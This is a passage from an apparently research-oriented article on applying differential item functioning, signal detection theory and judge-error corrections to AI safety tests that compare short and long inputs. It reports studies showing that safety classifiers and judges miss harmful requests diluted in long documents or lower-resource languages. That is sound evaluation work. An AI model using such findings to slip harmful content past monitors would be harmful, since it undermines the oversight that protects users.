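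The check also missed the problem of repeated runs. The 120 artificial students were repeated runs of six chatbots, so a test that behaved well on samples of real students, who are separate people, could still give false alarms on the chatbot data. To check for false alarms when comparing input lengths, an evaluator could swap the "500" and "50,000" labels for a random half of the models. This keeps each model's results together, and any items still flagged would be false alarms.

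### Lord's chi-square

Lord's chi-square compares the item's parameters directly. The analyst fits an item response model at each length, uses anchors to put the estimates on the same scale, and divides the squared difference by its variance. If only the difficulty b may change, the statistic is

χ² = (b at 50,000 − b at 500)² / (SE² at 50,000 + SE² at 500)

where SE is the standard error of each estimate. The full version tests a and b together, with a cut-off of 5.99 instead of 3.84.

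This formula also assumes separate groups. Suppose an item's difficulty rises by 0.8 and both standard errors are 0.3. The statistic is 0.64/0.18, or 3.6, which is just below significance. If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5 because the same models produced both, the variance of the difference is 0.09 instead of 0.18. The statistic is then 7.1, and the item has significant DIF.

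### Studies that come close to testing length

As of December 2026, no published DIF study appears to use input length as the grouping variable, for safety or for capability. In *Beyond Context Length*, the closest study in subject, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) gave four models 6,550 questions about documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Scores fell sharply with length when the evidence for an answer was scattered through the document, but stayed relatively stable when it was in one place. Length therefore affects some kinds of item more than others, as it would under DIF. But Qin and colleagues did not match models on a latent trait, and they compared different questions at different lengths instead of the same question at two lengths.

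*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, treats ways of presenting a question, such as the order of the answer options, as the groups in an invariance analysis. The dissertation points out that these groups differ from groups of people because changing the prompt can alter both the task's difficulty and the model's ability. Lengthening the input from 500 to 50,000 tokens can also alter both.

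The best template for a safety test is *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which compares languages. The study used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, to test 16 base models from five companies. It ran most of the models at several settings for the randomness of their output, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, giving 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 scored each response as a judge. On a sample of 300, its safe-or-unsafe labels matched one human evaluator's 93% of the time and another's 97% of the time.

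The study used ten answers per prompt, a number chosen after a simulation in which a single trait determined how safe each model was. In that simulation, the main statistical dimension captured 24% of the variation with one answer per prompt, because chance flips in the answers hid the pattern, and 73% with ten.

The study's item response model separates four possible reasons for an unsafe answer: the language model is generally less safe, it is less safe in that language, the prompt is hard in every language, or the language makes prompts harder. The remaining effect, specific to one prompt in one language, is the differential item functioning (DIF). English was the reference language.

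Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of the 61 model configurations were least safe in English, although earlier work had led them to expect the most failures in languages with little training data, such as Javanese. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok models answered unsafely 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand the other languages, and found that it had in only 2.2% of cases. On a second benchmark, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English.

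The 22 cases are not all independent, because settings of the same base model behave almost identically. When Zhang and colleagues kept one setting per base model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16. The proportion hardly changed, but six models from a few companies are weaker evidence than 22 independent cases would be. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to assume that long inputs make every model less safe.

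The DIF was largest in the languages with the least training data. Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of the non-anchor prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili had extra difficulty that exceeded the general effect of the language, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Prompts about theft and weapons were among the most affected. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation, but the analysis did reveal some bad translations, such as "warm a car" for "hot-wire a car". In a comparison of short and long inputs, listing the items with the most extreme DIF could similarly help evaluators find long versions in which the surrounding document has changed the request.

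### A multi-group model for input length

With input length L in place of language, the model of Zhang and colleagues becomes

P(safe) = σ(a_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (b_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

for model j and item i. It extends the two-parameter model with three terms that are zero at the reference length, here 500 tokens.

| Term | Meaning in the language study | Meaning for input length |
|---|---|---|
| a_i | How sharply a prompt separates safer from less safe models | The same, for an item |
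| θ_j | Model j's safety in English | Model j's safety at 500 tokens |
| δ_jL | Model j's own change in another language | Model j's own change at length L |
| b_i | Difficulty of the prompt in English | Difficulty of the item at 500 tokens |
| γ_L | Difficulty that a language adds to every prompt | Difficulty that length L adds to every item |
| τ_iL | Extra difficulty of one prompt in one language | Extra difficulty of one item at length L, which is its DIF |

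For example, if an item has a = 1.5 and b = 0 and a model has θ = 1, the chance of a safe response at 500 tokens is 0.82. Suppose that at 50,000 tokens, δ = −0.2, γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.7. Without τ, the chance would be σ(1.5 × (0.8 − 0.5)), or 0.61. With τ, it is σ(1.5 × (0.8 − 1.2)), or 0.35. Of the 47-point drop, 21 points come from changes that affect the model's results on every item, and 26 come from τ, which applies only to this item.

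A large γ_L means that safety scores are lower overall at 50,000 tokens, but the ranking of models may stay the same. If the δ_jL vary widely between models, the ranking changes. Large values of τ_iL identify items whose long versions need inspection.

Like the two-parameter model, the equation cannot separate harder items from less safe models, because adding 0.3 to both γ and every model's δ leaves all the predicted probabilities the same. Anchors with τ = 0 don't help, because they fix only the difference between γ and the individual items' shifts. To conclude that models are less safe at 50,000 tokens, an analyst must also set γ to zero, which assumes that the anchors have not become harder at all. The average δ then measures the change in the models. Zhang and colleagues needed only the weaker assumption that a language affected their anchors no more than it affected prompts in general.

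The equation also uses a single discrimination for each item at all lengths. If the judge makes more mistakes on long documents, the discriminations will fall, which will bias the estimates of δ, γ and τ. An analyst can let the discrimination, a, vary with length and test whether the fit improves, but this requires more data and anchors with stable discriminations.

### DIF in translated capability tests

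It is hard to guess from safety tests alone how common DIF might be. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) looked for it in two translated capability benchmarks, using about 100 models with under 20 billion parameters. MGSM consists of school-level maths problems, and Global MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The researchers fitted a separate item response model for each language, used anchors to remove the language's overall difficulty, and tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than in English.

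On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items had significant DIF. The MMLU figure ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. Among flagged items on the two benchmarks, the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by roughly 38 percentage points.

These percentages exclude the anchors, the quarter of items whose difficulty rankings were most stable across languages. On MGSM, Dhar and colleagues used 63 of the 250 items as anchors and tested the other 187. If the anchors had no DIF, about 36% of all the items had it. Even so, translation often substantially changed the difficulty of maths problems it was supposed to leave unchanged. Adding a 50,000-token document changes a prompt more visibly than translating it does, but we can't infer from that how much DIF the document would cause.

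Difficulty was nevertheless the most stable parameter. Discrimination estimates had an average correlation of only 0.10 between languages on MGSM. Estimates from two halves of the model pool in the same language had a correlation of 0.61, so noise alone doesn't explain the instability. Dhar and colleagues could not find anchors with stable discriminations, so they tested only difficulty. An analyst comparing input lengths could have the same problem.

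Items can also have DIF even when their order of difficulty is similar across groups. MMLU's science subjects, which included medicine, had more consistent difficulty rankings across languages than the other subjects, yet STEM had the highest share of items with DIF, at 45%.

### Few models and related families

Psychometricians developed these methods for exams with hundreds or thousands of test takers. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026), Jiang, Kwon and colleagues warn that AI benchmarks often don't meet those conditions. In *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents, Bulut cites their finding that 30 test takers are too few to estimate item parameters well. He also follows their advice to simulate data from the fitted model and check whether the analysis recovers the values used in the simulation.

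Larger pools of models are possible for short prompts. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks with 192 language models. At 50,000 tokens, each response costs far more, and some older or smaller models can't process an input that long. Dropping those models from the analysis at both lengths keeps the comparison fair but shrinks the pool.

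Bulut's results show how imprecise estimates from a small pool can be. He estimated how much of an agent's ability came from the language model and how much from the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and prompts. Most models on the leaderboard had run in only one scaffold, which made the two hard to separate. Among 10 models and 10 scaffolds that overlapped, the language model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, with an interval from 54% to 93%. Testing every model at every length avoids the lack of overlap, but ten models would still leave wide intervals.

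Related models reduce the effective number of models further. An analyst can resample whole model families instead of single models, but with five families, as in the language study, the resulting interval would be very rough.

### Saturated items

DIF tests need items that some models pass and others fail. Suppose all 60 responses to an item are safe at 500 tokens and 48 of 60 are safe at 50,000. B, the number of unsafe responses at 500 tokens, is then zero in every band, so the Mantel-Haenszel formula divides by zero. An item response model has a similar problem, because it fits better the lower it sets the item's difficulty at 500 tokens. The data show that the item was easy at 500 tokens but not how easy, so we can't estimate how much harder it became at 50,000.

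When Zhang and colleagues used Mantel-Haenszel to check their main analysis, about 32% of the combinations of prompt and language gave no usable result because some bands were empty or nearly so. They considered only prompts for which between 5% and 95% of responses were safe as anchors.

A study of input length would have to apply such a filter at both lengths, which could remove many of the items that matter most. If every model refuses a request at 500 tokens and some fulfil it at 50,000, that is a serious finding for a developer, even though no one can estimate the item's DIF precisely. Evaluators should report the raw counts for such items instead of discarding them.

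### Circular anchor selection

Anchors put the two lengths on one scale, but most methods for finding anchors already need a common scale. Zhang and colleagues first tried purification, which left no anchors because hardly any prompt behaved the same way in all ten languages. They then computed Lord's chi-square between English and each other language, averaged the results, and kept the 40 prompts with the lowest averages. The model held τ close to zero for these prompts, without forcing it to be exactly zero. Comparing two lengths would be less demanding, since an anchor would have to behave the same way at only one other length.

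Logistic regression, which does not need the common scale, partly supported the choice of anchors. Their median differential item functioning (DIF) statistic was 20.0, compared with 51.8 for the other eligible prompts. But the regression also flagged the average anchor for non-uniform DIF in three of the nine other languages, so the anchors were stable only relative to the other prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated data in which they knew which prompts were free of DIF. The table shows the percentage of the 40 selected anchors that had DIF. Choosing anchors at random would give about the percentage in the first column.

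| Prompts with DIF | Half harder, half easier | All harder | Mix estimated from the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 17.3% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 27.0% |

The method works well when the shifts balance out. When the shifts all go in the same direction and affect half the prompts, it does worse than picking anchors at random. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the last column is only a consistency check, because they estimated the mix with the same anchors they were testing.

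The "all harder" column may be the most relevant to input length, since long documents could make many requests harder to recognise as harmful and make few easier to recognise.

Splitting the models keeps a model's own lucky or unlucky responses from influencing which items it is scored on. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) divided models by owner into two halves, used one half to find the items with the least DIF between model families, scored the other half on those items, and then swapped the halves. Splitting would not help if long documents shifted most items in the same direction for all models, because both halves would then lead to the same wrong anchors. To guard against that, evaluators need to choose at least some anchors before they see the responses, based on how they built the long versions.

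## Building short and long versions of the same item

The simplest way to make a 50,000-token version of a 500-token item is to keep the request and add text around it. But the added text changes more than the token count, so if the item then shows differential item functioning (DIF), an analyst can attribute this to length only after ruling out the other changes.

### What changes along with length

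Adding text to an item shrinks the request's share of the input. A 50-token request for a phishing email makes up 10% of a 500-token input and 0.1% of a 50,000-token one. A model may also handle the request differently depending on whether it appears at the start, in the middle or at the end. The topic of the added text can make a request look more legitimate, as the IT manual did in the earlier example. If the text is presented as a conversation, the number of turns rises and the model's own replies become part of the input. The judge may also have more to read.

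When several features of a test change together, the result is hard to interpret. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often eight models refused harmful tasks after a single exchange and in agent tasks with several turns. The rates differed by about 6 percentage points on average, and four models refused more in the multi-turn tasks while four refused less. The paper does not treat this as a controlled comparison because the prompt format and the available tools also differed.

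*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) varies the earlier turns more cleanly. Four conversations end with the same request, word for word. In one, nothing comes before it. In the others, it follows a bigger request of the same kind that the model was expected to refuse, an unrelated request that it was expected to refuse, or an easy request that it was expected to answer. If the two conversations with an earlier refusal give different results, the content of the earlier turn matters, not only the refusal itself.

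A length study would need one more condition, with the same added text in a single message, because the number of tokens usually rises with the number of turns, though not in proportion. *ObjexMT* (2025) tests judges on multi-turn attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Its conversations with more turns were longer overall but had less text per turn.

### A matched design

One workable design starts from a reference version of 50,000 tokens and changes one factor at a time.

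| Factor | Reference version (50,000 tokens) | Changed version (50,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful text | Request appears once (0.1%) | Request repeated 100 times (10%) |
| Position | End | Beginning, or middle |
| Topic of the added text | Unrelated to the request | Related to the request |
| Turns | One message | Same text spread over 40 messages |

With the 500-token version, that makes seven versions of each request. The evaluator scripts the model's side of the 40-message conversation so every model reads the same text. By changing one factor at a time, the evaluator cannot tell whether two factors reinforce each other, for example whether position matters more at 50,000 tokens than at 500. To test this, the evaluator would also have to vary the position in the 500-token version.

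Each version needs a harmless counterpart, such as a request for a genuine password reminder in place of the phishing email. *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, pairs every harmful task with a benign one. At its high effort setting, Claude Opus 5 ended 32.0% of the harmful runs and 34.4% of the benign runs without a valid action. Without the benign runs, the result on harmful tasks might have been mistaken for caution.

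The share of harmful text in an input is its amount divided by the total length, so no design can lengthen the input while holding both the share and the amount constant. Adding neutral filler keeps the amount constant but lowers the share, while repeating the request keeps the share constant but raises the amount. Any estimate of the effect of "length alone" therefore depends on an assumption about how much the share or the amount matters.

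### Dilution and length in LongGuard

In *LongGuard*, published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues built both kinds of input and used them to test safety classifiers, which label a text safe or unsafe. A chat model instead has to respond to the request, and it may recognise the harm and comply anyway, or miss the request altogether. We therefore cannot infer how often a chat model would refuse at 32,768 words from a classifier's detection rate at that length. But safety benchmarks also use classifiers of this kind as judges, so the results are directly relevant to scoring.

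The researchers took harmful and harmless samples from 17 safety benchmarks and built inputs at eight lengths from 256 to 32,768 words, or roughly 340 to 44,000 tokens. In the main test, they surrounded each sample with passages from English Wikipedia, after removing passages flagged by any of a set of classifiers. This gave 2,200 harmful and 1,600 harmless inputs at each length. In the control test, they filled the input with copies of a harmful sample. The table gives the average share of harmful inputs that the classifiers flagged.

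| Harmful sample | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounded by neutral text | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 |
| Repeated to fill the input | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 |

The classifiers' accuracy on harmless inputs rose by only 1.3 points on average in the main test. Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss of detection comes mostly from dilution, the falling share of harmful text, and less from length itself.

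The conclusion is sound, but the 17.9 points do not measure the effect of length alone. Repetition gives a classifier many chances to detect the harm, which could offset some of the effect of length. The comparison also depends on the scale. The fall with repeated text is 35% as large as the fall with neutral text when measured in percentage points, and 46% as large in log odds, the scale that DIF analyses use.

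Two further results support dilution. The classifiers flagged 73.7% of prompts when the harmful sample made up at least half of the prompt, compared with 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. Chen and colleagues also measured attention in six classifiers. As prompts of mostly neutral text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the classifiers' attention to the harmful sample at the moment of decision fell to between a third and a fifth of its level at 256 words. With repeated text, this attention rose.

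The six classifiers were then tested on inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words with parts hidden. They flagged 47.8% of the harmful inputs when everything was visible, and 70.2% when only the harmful sample and the standard template were visible. When an equal amount of random filler was visible instead of the sample, they still flagged 24.0%. Some apparent detections at these lengths may therefore be false alarms that happen to fall on harmful inputs.

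Hiding text has side effects. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by at least 7.9% when 30,000 hidden tokens separated the evidence from the question, and attributes the loss to length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes this kind of inference. On a retrieval task with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, accuracy was 96% to 99% when the model could see the filler and 48% to 54% when it could not. The paper's explanation is that hidden tokens leave gaps between positions, and models never encounter such gaps in training. Blank space can also lower scores. A small model scored 36.0% on a multiple-choice test with 4,096 tokens of blank space, compared with 57.5% with the same amount of neutral prose.

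Both papers measured ability, not safety, but their disagreement is a good reason for evaluators to use at least two kinds of filler before they attribute a change to length.

### Position and surrounding text

In *LongGuard*, the effect of position depended on length. Chen and colleagues placed each sample at one of five points, from the start to the end. In 256-word prompts, the classifiers detected harmful text at either end about 7 points more often than in the middle. In 16,384-word prompts, the gap was 31 points. An experiment that always put the request in the middle would therefore find a larger effect of length than one that always put it at an edge. Always putting it at the end is not a safe choice either, because detection there fell from 55% to 31% at 32,768 words. When the classifiers were checking a model's response instead of a prompt, they did best with harmful text at the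 start.

In *LongGuard*, detection was 2 to 4 points higher when the surrounding passages were about the same topic as the harmful sample, perhaps because they kept risk-related ideas active. The IT manual in the earlier example had the opposite effect. Wikipedia passages rarely make a request look authorised, so the small effect in *LongGuard* doesn't show that the effect of realistic workplace documents would also be small.

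Chen and colleagues also replaced the English Wikipedia text with chat logs, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia text. Between 256 and 32,768 words, the six classifiers' average detection rate fell by 41 points in chat logs, 35 in code and 33 in Chinese Wikipedia text. At 32,768 words, the average rate was 27% in chat logs and 49% in code. A single "50,000-token score" would hide differences of that size.

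The previous section recommended choosing some anchor items before seeing any responses. *LongGuard* rules out using a request surrounded by neutral text as an anchor, at least for classifiers, even though nothing in that text gives a model a reason to read the request differently.

### Whether the classifiers keep their ranking

Chen and colleagues do not compare the classifiers' rankings at different lengths, but their table of results contains the data needed to do so. The table has 15 rows for 13 classifiers because two of them can also label a text "controversial". Each of those two has one row that counts the label as unsafe (the strict setting) and one that counts it as safe (the loose setting). Across all 15 rows, Spearman's rank correlation between detection at 256 words and at 32,768 words is about 0.70, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The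 correlation is 0.65 if each classifier is counted once, using the strict setting for the two that have both.

WildGuard accounts for most of the disagreement. It ranked fourth at 256 words, where it flagged 86% of harmful inputs, and fourteenth at 32,768 words, where it flagged 2 out of 2,200. Without WildGuard, the correlation over the remaining 14 rows is 0.89. Its rank fell partly because of formatting failures. At 32,768 words, about 40% of its outputs could not be read as a label, and Chen and colleagues counted each of these as a wrong answer. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard rose from sixth place to first because it lost only 15 points.

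A 256-word test would have given a buyer a fair idea of how the classifiers ranked, with one severe exception. The correlation comes from a small set of classifiers, several of which share a base model, and it doesn't show how well chat models keep their ranking.

### Harmful sentences among harmless ones

Chat models can also act as detectors. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (October 2025), Ghorbanpour and Fraser gave three open chat models numbered lists of sentences and asked which ones were harmful. The models were LLaMA-3, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral, each with seven or eight billion parameters. The sentences came from datasets of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. Ghorbanpour and Fraser varied the length of the list (600 to 6,000 tokens), the share of harmful sentences (5% to 50%), their position, and whether the harm was explicit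 or implicit. They repeated each setting 128 times with different sentences.

One experiment isolated dilution by keeping the number of harmful sentences fixed and adding harmless ones. The models then found fewer of the harmful sentences, and more of the sentences they picked were harmless. In 1,500-token lists, the models generally did best when the harmful sentences were in the first third and worst when they were in the last third. In *LongGuard*, however, the end of a prompt was usually a good position, so evaluators can't assume that position has the same effect in every task. Explicit harm was easier to find than implicit harm. In lists of 15,000 and 30,000 tokens, results for Qwen-2.5 and Mistral, which can read longer inputs, varied with the share of harmful text in the same way.

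The models were better at estimating how many sentences were harmful than at finding them. When LLaMA-3 judged sentences from the hate-speech dataset one at a time, it flagged 71% of them, although only 38% were hate speech. When it judged them in a list, the share it flagged was much closer to the true share, but it missed more of the harmful sentences, as one would expect if it had become more reluctant to flag anything. The answer format also changed from yes or no to a list of numbers, so comparing single sentences with lists does not isolate the effect of length. Comparisons between lists avoid this problem.

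Ghorbanpour and Fraser assembled the lists from random sentences, which let them control each factor but left the text without any natural flow. They also asked the models to look for harm, which a user requesting a phishing email would not do. The study did not test whether the models would refuse such a request.

### Harmless items and signal detection

A classifier may miss more harmful text at 32,768 words because it has become worse at telling harmful text from harmless text, or because its threshold for flagging text has risen. Signal detection theory can separate these two explanations if the test includes harmless items.

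The theory assumes that each input gives the classifier some amount of evidence of harm, and that it flags the input if the evidence exceeds a threshold. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, the sensitivity d′ is the distance between the average evidence from harmful and harmless inputs, measured in units of their spread. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A higher c means that the classifier flags less. With H for the share of harmful inputs flagged and F for the share of harmless inputs flagged,

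d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Chen and colleagues do not report d′ or c, but their rates are enough to calculate both. At 256 words, LlamaGuard3-8B flagged 66.1% of harmful and 7.9% of harmless inputs. The z values are 0.42 and −1.41, so d′ is 1.83 and c is 0.50. At 32,768 words, it flagged 14.5% and 1.75%. The z values are −1.06 and −2.11, so d′ is 1.05 and c is 1.58. The drop in d′ means the model distinguished harmful from harmless inputs less well at the longer length, and the rise in c means its threshold for flagging was higher.

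The change in threshold (c) lowered detection more than the change in sensitivity (d′) did. If only c had changed, detection would have fallen from 66% to 25%. If only d′ had changed, it would have fallen to 51%, and false alarms would have risen to 15%. The next table shows the same calculation for two other classifiers whose outputs were all readable at 32,768 words.

| Classifier | d′ at 256 words | d′ at 32,768 words | c at 256 words | c at 32,768 words |
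|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 1.83 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 1.84 | 0.77 | −0.48 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 2.19 | 1.24 | −0.07 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, loose | 1.96 | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.78 |

PolyGuard still flagged 50% of harmful inputs at 32,768 words, more than three times as many as LlamaGuard3. But its sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones, was lower. It caught more because it flagged inputs more readily, including 22% of the harmless ones. A ranking by detection rate alone, such as the one used to calculate the correlation of 0.70, mixes sensitivity with readiness to flag.

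The Qwen3Guard rows offer a check on the method. Switching from strict to loose changes only what counts as a flag, so d′ should stay the same. Instead, it drops by about 0.2 at both lengths, which suggests that the simple formulas are wrong to assume equal spread in the evidence from harmful and harmless inputs. That assumption does not explain the fall in d′ between lengths, which is more than 0.9 in both settings.

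Other studies of language models also find that d′ changes under manipulations meant to affect only c. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports an average change of 0.14 in d′ from such manipulations. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that raising the randomness of the output both increased sensitivity and shifted the criterion. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in d′ between 500 and 50,000 tokens would therefore be weak evidence of a real change.

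Extreme rates are another problem. ShieldGemma flagged nothing at 32,768 words, and because z(0) is infinite, d′ and c can't be calculated without a correction. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses a standard one that adds 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total. For ShieldGemma, this gives a d′ of about −0.1 and a c of about 3.5, but both figures depend on the number of inputs in the test, so they show only that the classifier had stopped flagging. The repeated-text test in *LongGuard* contained only harmful samples, so we can't tell whether its 17.9-point fall came from a change in sensitivity or in the threshold.

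The same analysis works for chat models if a refusal counts as a flag. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Across 13 models, the average c was 0.30 with instructions to prioritise refusing and 0.55 with instructions to answer directly, and c was lower with the refusal instructions in every model. Effects on d′ were smaller and differed between models. Three of the 13 models answered only about 30 requests each, so their individual results are rough. An evaluator could test length with the same design by replacing the system prompts with 500-token and 50,000-token contexts.

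For a DIF analysis, the harmless items help identify what has changed. If a model becomes less likely to refuse requests of either kind at 50,000 tokens, harmful items become harder and harmless items, where the correct response is to help, become easier. If it becomes worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, both kinds of item tend to become harder. A test with only harmful items would show the same pattern in either case.

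### The judge's accuracy at each length

A judge's errors can create a difference between lengths even if the models behave identically. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula. If s is the true share of safe responses, q₁ the chance that the judge labels a safe response safe, and q₀ the chance that it labels an unsafe response unsafe, the expected score is

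p = s × q₁ + (1 − s) × (1 − q₀)

Suppose 70% of responses are safe at both 500 and 50,000 tokens, and the judge correctly labels 95% of the safe responses at both lengths (q₁ = 0.95). If it also correctly labels 90% of the unsafe responses at 500 tokens (q₀ = 0.90), the score there is 69.5%. If it correctly labels only 60% of them at 50,000 tokens (q₀ = 0.60), the score rises to 78.5%. The models appear 9 points safer at 50,000 tokens because the judge misses more unsafe responses.

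Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

s = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With the right error rates for each length, the correction returns 70% at both lengths. If the evaluator checks the judge only at 500 tokens and uses those error rates for both lengths, the corrected score at 50,000 tokens is 81%, which is further from the truth than the raw score. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this mistake in comparisons between models. In one case involving biology questions, using the same correction for both models gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate one.

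Humans therefore need to label a sample of responses at each length. In an example from Lee and colleagues with a fairly weak judge, about 200 labelled responses narrowed the 95% interval for the corrected score to less than 10 points, so two lengths would need about 400. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) took this approach for agents with and without stored memories, and had human annotators check the judge on 855 pairs of responses. The judge flagged almost every response that the annotators considered unsafe, but they considered only 50% to 69% of the flagged responses unsafe.

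A judge does not necessarily get worse as its input gets longer. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges assess the quality of texts averaging 9,250 tokens. Accuracy fell with length on three of six datasets but showed no steady decline on the others, including creative writing. In *ObjexMT*, judges were least reliable on the shortest quarter of the transcripts. By contrast, Martin and Roger found in *Classifier Context Rot* that frontier models overlook coding agents' dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts, which can exceed 500,000 tokens. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes that a longer record of an agent's steps makes an overseer more likely to reject correct work.

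A judge validated on one kind of text may be unreliable on another. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama-Guard-3-8B was the judge and agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses. In *LongGuard*, the same classifier flagged only 14.5% of harmful samples at 32,768 words. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven judges, including versions of three other classifiers from *LongGuard*, on Chinese safety questions. It found that the judges' reliability depended on both the type of harm and how the request was disguised.

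An evaluator can show the judge only the model's response, as Gupta and Tanwisuth did, so that the judge reads about the same amount whether the model was given 500 or 50,000 tokens. But the judge then can't tell whether a list of account-recovery steps comes from the company's own manual or would help someone break into a colleague's email. When an item's label depends on the document, the judge and the people who check the judge all have to read the document.

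## Does a short-input score predict a long-input score?

A judge that overlooks unsafe responses in long documents makes the long-input scores misleading, but they may still be predictable from the short-input scores. Suppose each model in a set is as safe at 50,000 tokens as at 500. The judge makes no mistakes at 500 tokens but overlooks half of the unsafe responses at 50,000. A model that scores 60 at 500 tokens then scores 80 at 50,000, and a model that scores 80 at 500 tokens scores 90. Every long-input score is 50 plus half the short-input score, so a straight line predicts it perfectly even though the long-input test is badly biased.

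An invariant test can also predict poorly. Suppose length has no effect at all, and the models' true rates of safe responses average 95% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On a test of 100 items, chance adds an error with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, which is larger than the real differences between the models. Scores on 100 short items and 100 long items would have a correlation of only 0.32. With 2,000 items at each length, the correlation would be 0.90. In general,

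observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of short score × reliability of long score)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models.

### Why equal prediction is not evidence of an unbiased test

A test has prediction invariance if the same score predicts the same outcome in every group. If the groups are input lengths, the outcome could be the share of safe responses in real use at each length. Equal prediction does not prove that a test is unbiased. Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, criticises influential studies of group differences in intelligence for assuming that it does, and notes that the American testing standards of 1999 called equal prediction a broadly accepted definition of an unbiased test.

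Two years earlier, the psychometrician Roger Millsap had shown that the inference is wrong. As Borsboom summarises it, if two groups differ in their average trait level and a test has prediction invariance, the test must have measurement bias. A test with measurement invariance will therefore generally need a different prediction equation for each group.

The conflict comes from measurement error. Suppose a score equals the trait plus random error, with reliability ρ, and the outcome in real use equals the trait on average. The best prediction for a model with score x is

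predicted outcome = ρx + (1 − ρ)μ

where μ is the average trait level in the group. If ρ is 0.8, and μ is 70 at 500 tokens and 50 at 50,000, a score of 60 predicts an outcome of 62 at 500 tokens and 58 at 50,000. A model that scores 60 where the average is 70 has probably been a little unlucky, and one that scores 60 where the average is 50 has probably been a little lucky. The test itself treats both lengths alike. To make a score of 60 predict the same outcome at both, it would have to give models 5 extra points at 500 tokens for the same trait level, which is measurement bias.

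In this example, the conflict disappears if the average trait is the same at both lengths or the scores contain no error, but neither is likely for safety tests.

Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, examined both kinds of invariance in admissions data from 176 American colleges and universities. They rejected measurement invariance of the SAT mathematics test in 74.5% of the comparisons between Black and White students. Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than White students with the same level of the latent trait. When they allowed for measurement error, nearly a quarter of the significant group differences in predicted college grades were no longer significant, so a difference in prediction can come from noise in the test.

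Pass marks have a similar problem. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) shows that an invariant test generally produces unequal error rates when groups differ in their average trait. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) later corrected and generalised parts of that work. Suppose a developer uses the same pass mark at 500 and 50,000 tokens, and models are less safe on average at 50,000. At 50,000 tokens, more of the models that are safe enough to pass will be only just safe enough, so measurement error will fail a larger share of them. A larger share of the models that pass will also be ones that should have failed.

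Millsap and Meredith (1992) concluded in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias* that observed scores alone cannot, in general, establish either bias or its absence. A correlation between short and long scores therefore can't show whether a safety test is invariant. A developer can still use it to judge whether the short test is a useful substitute for the long one.

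### Sixteen models with and without a document

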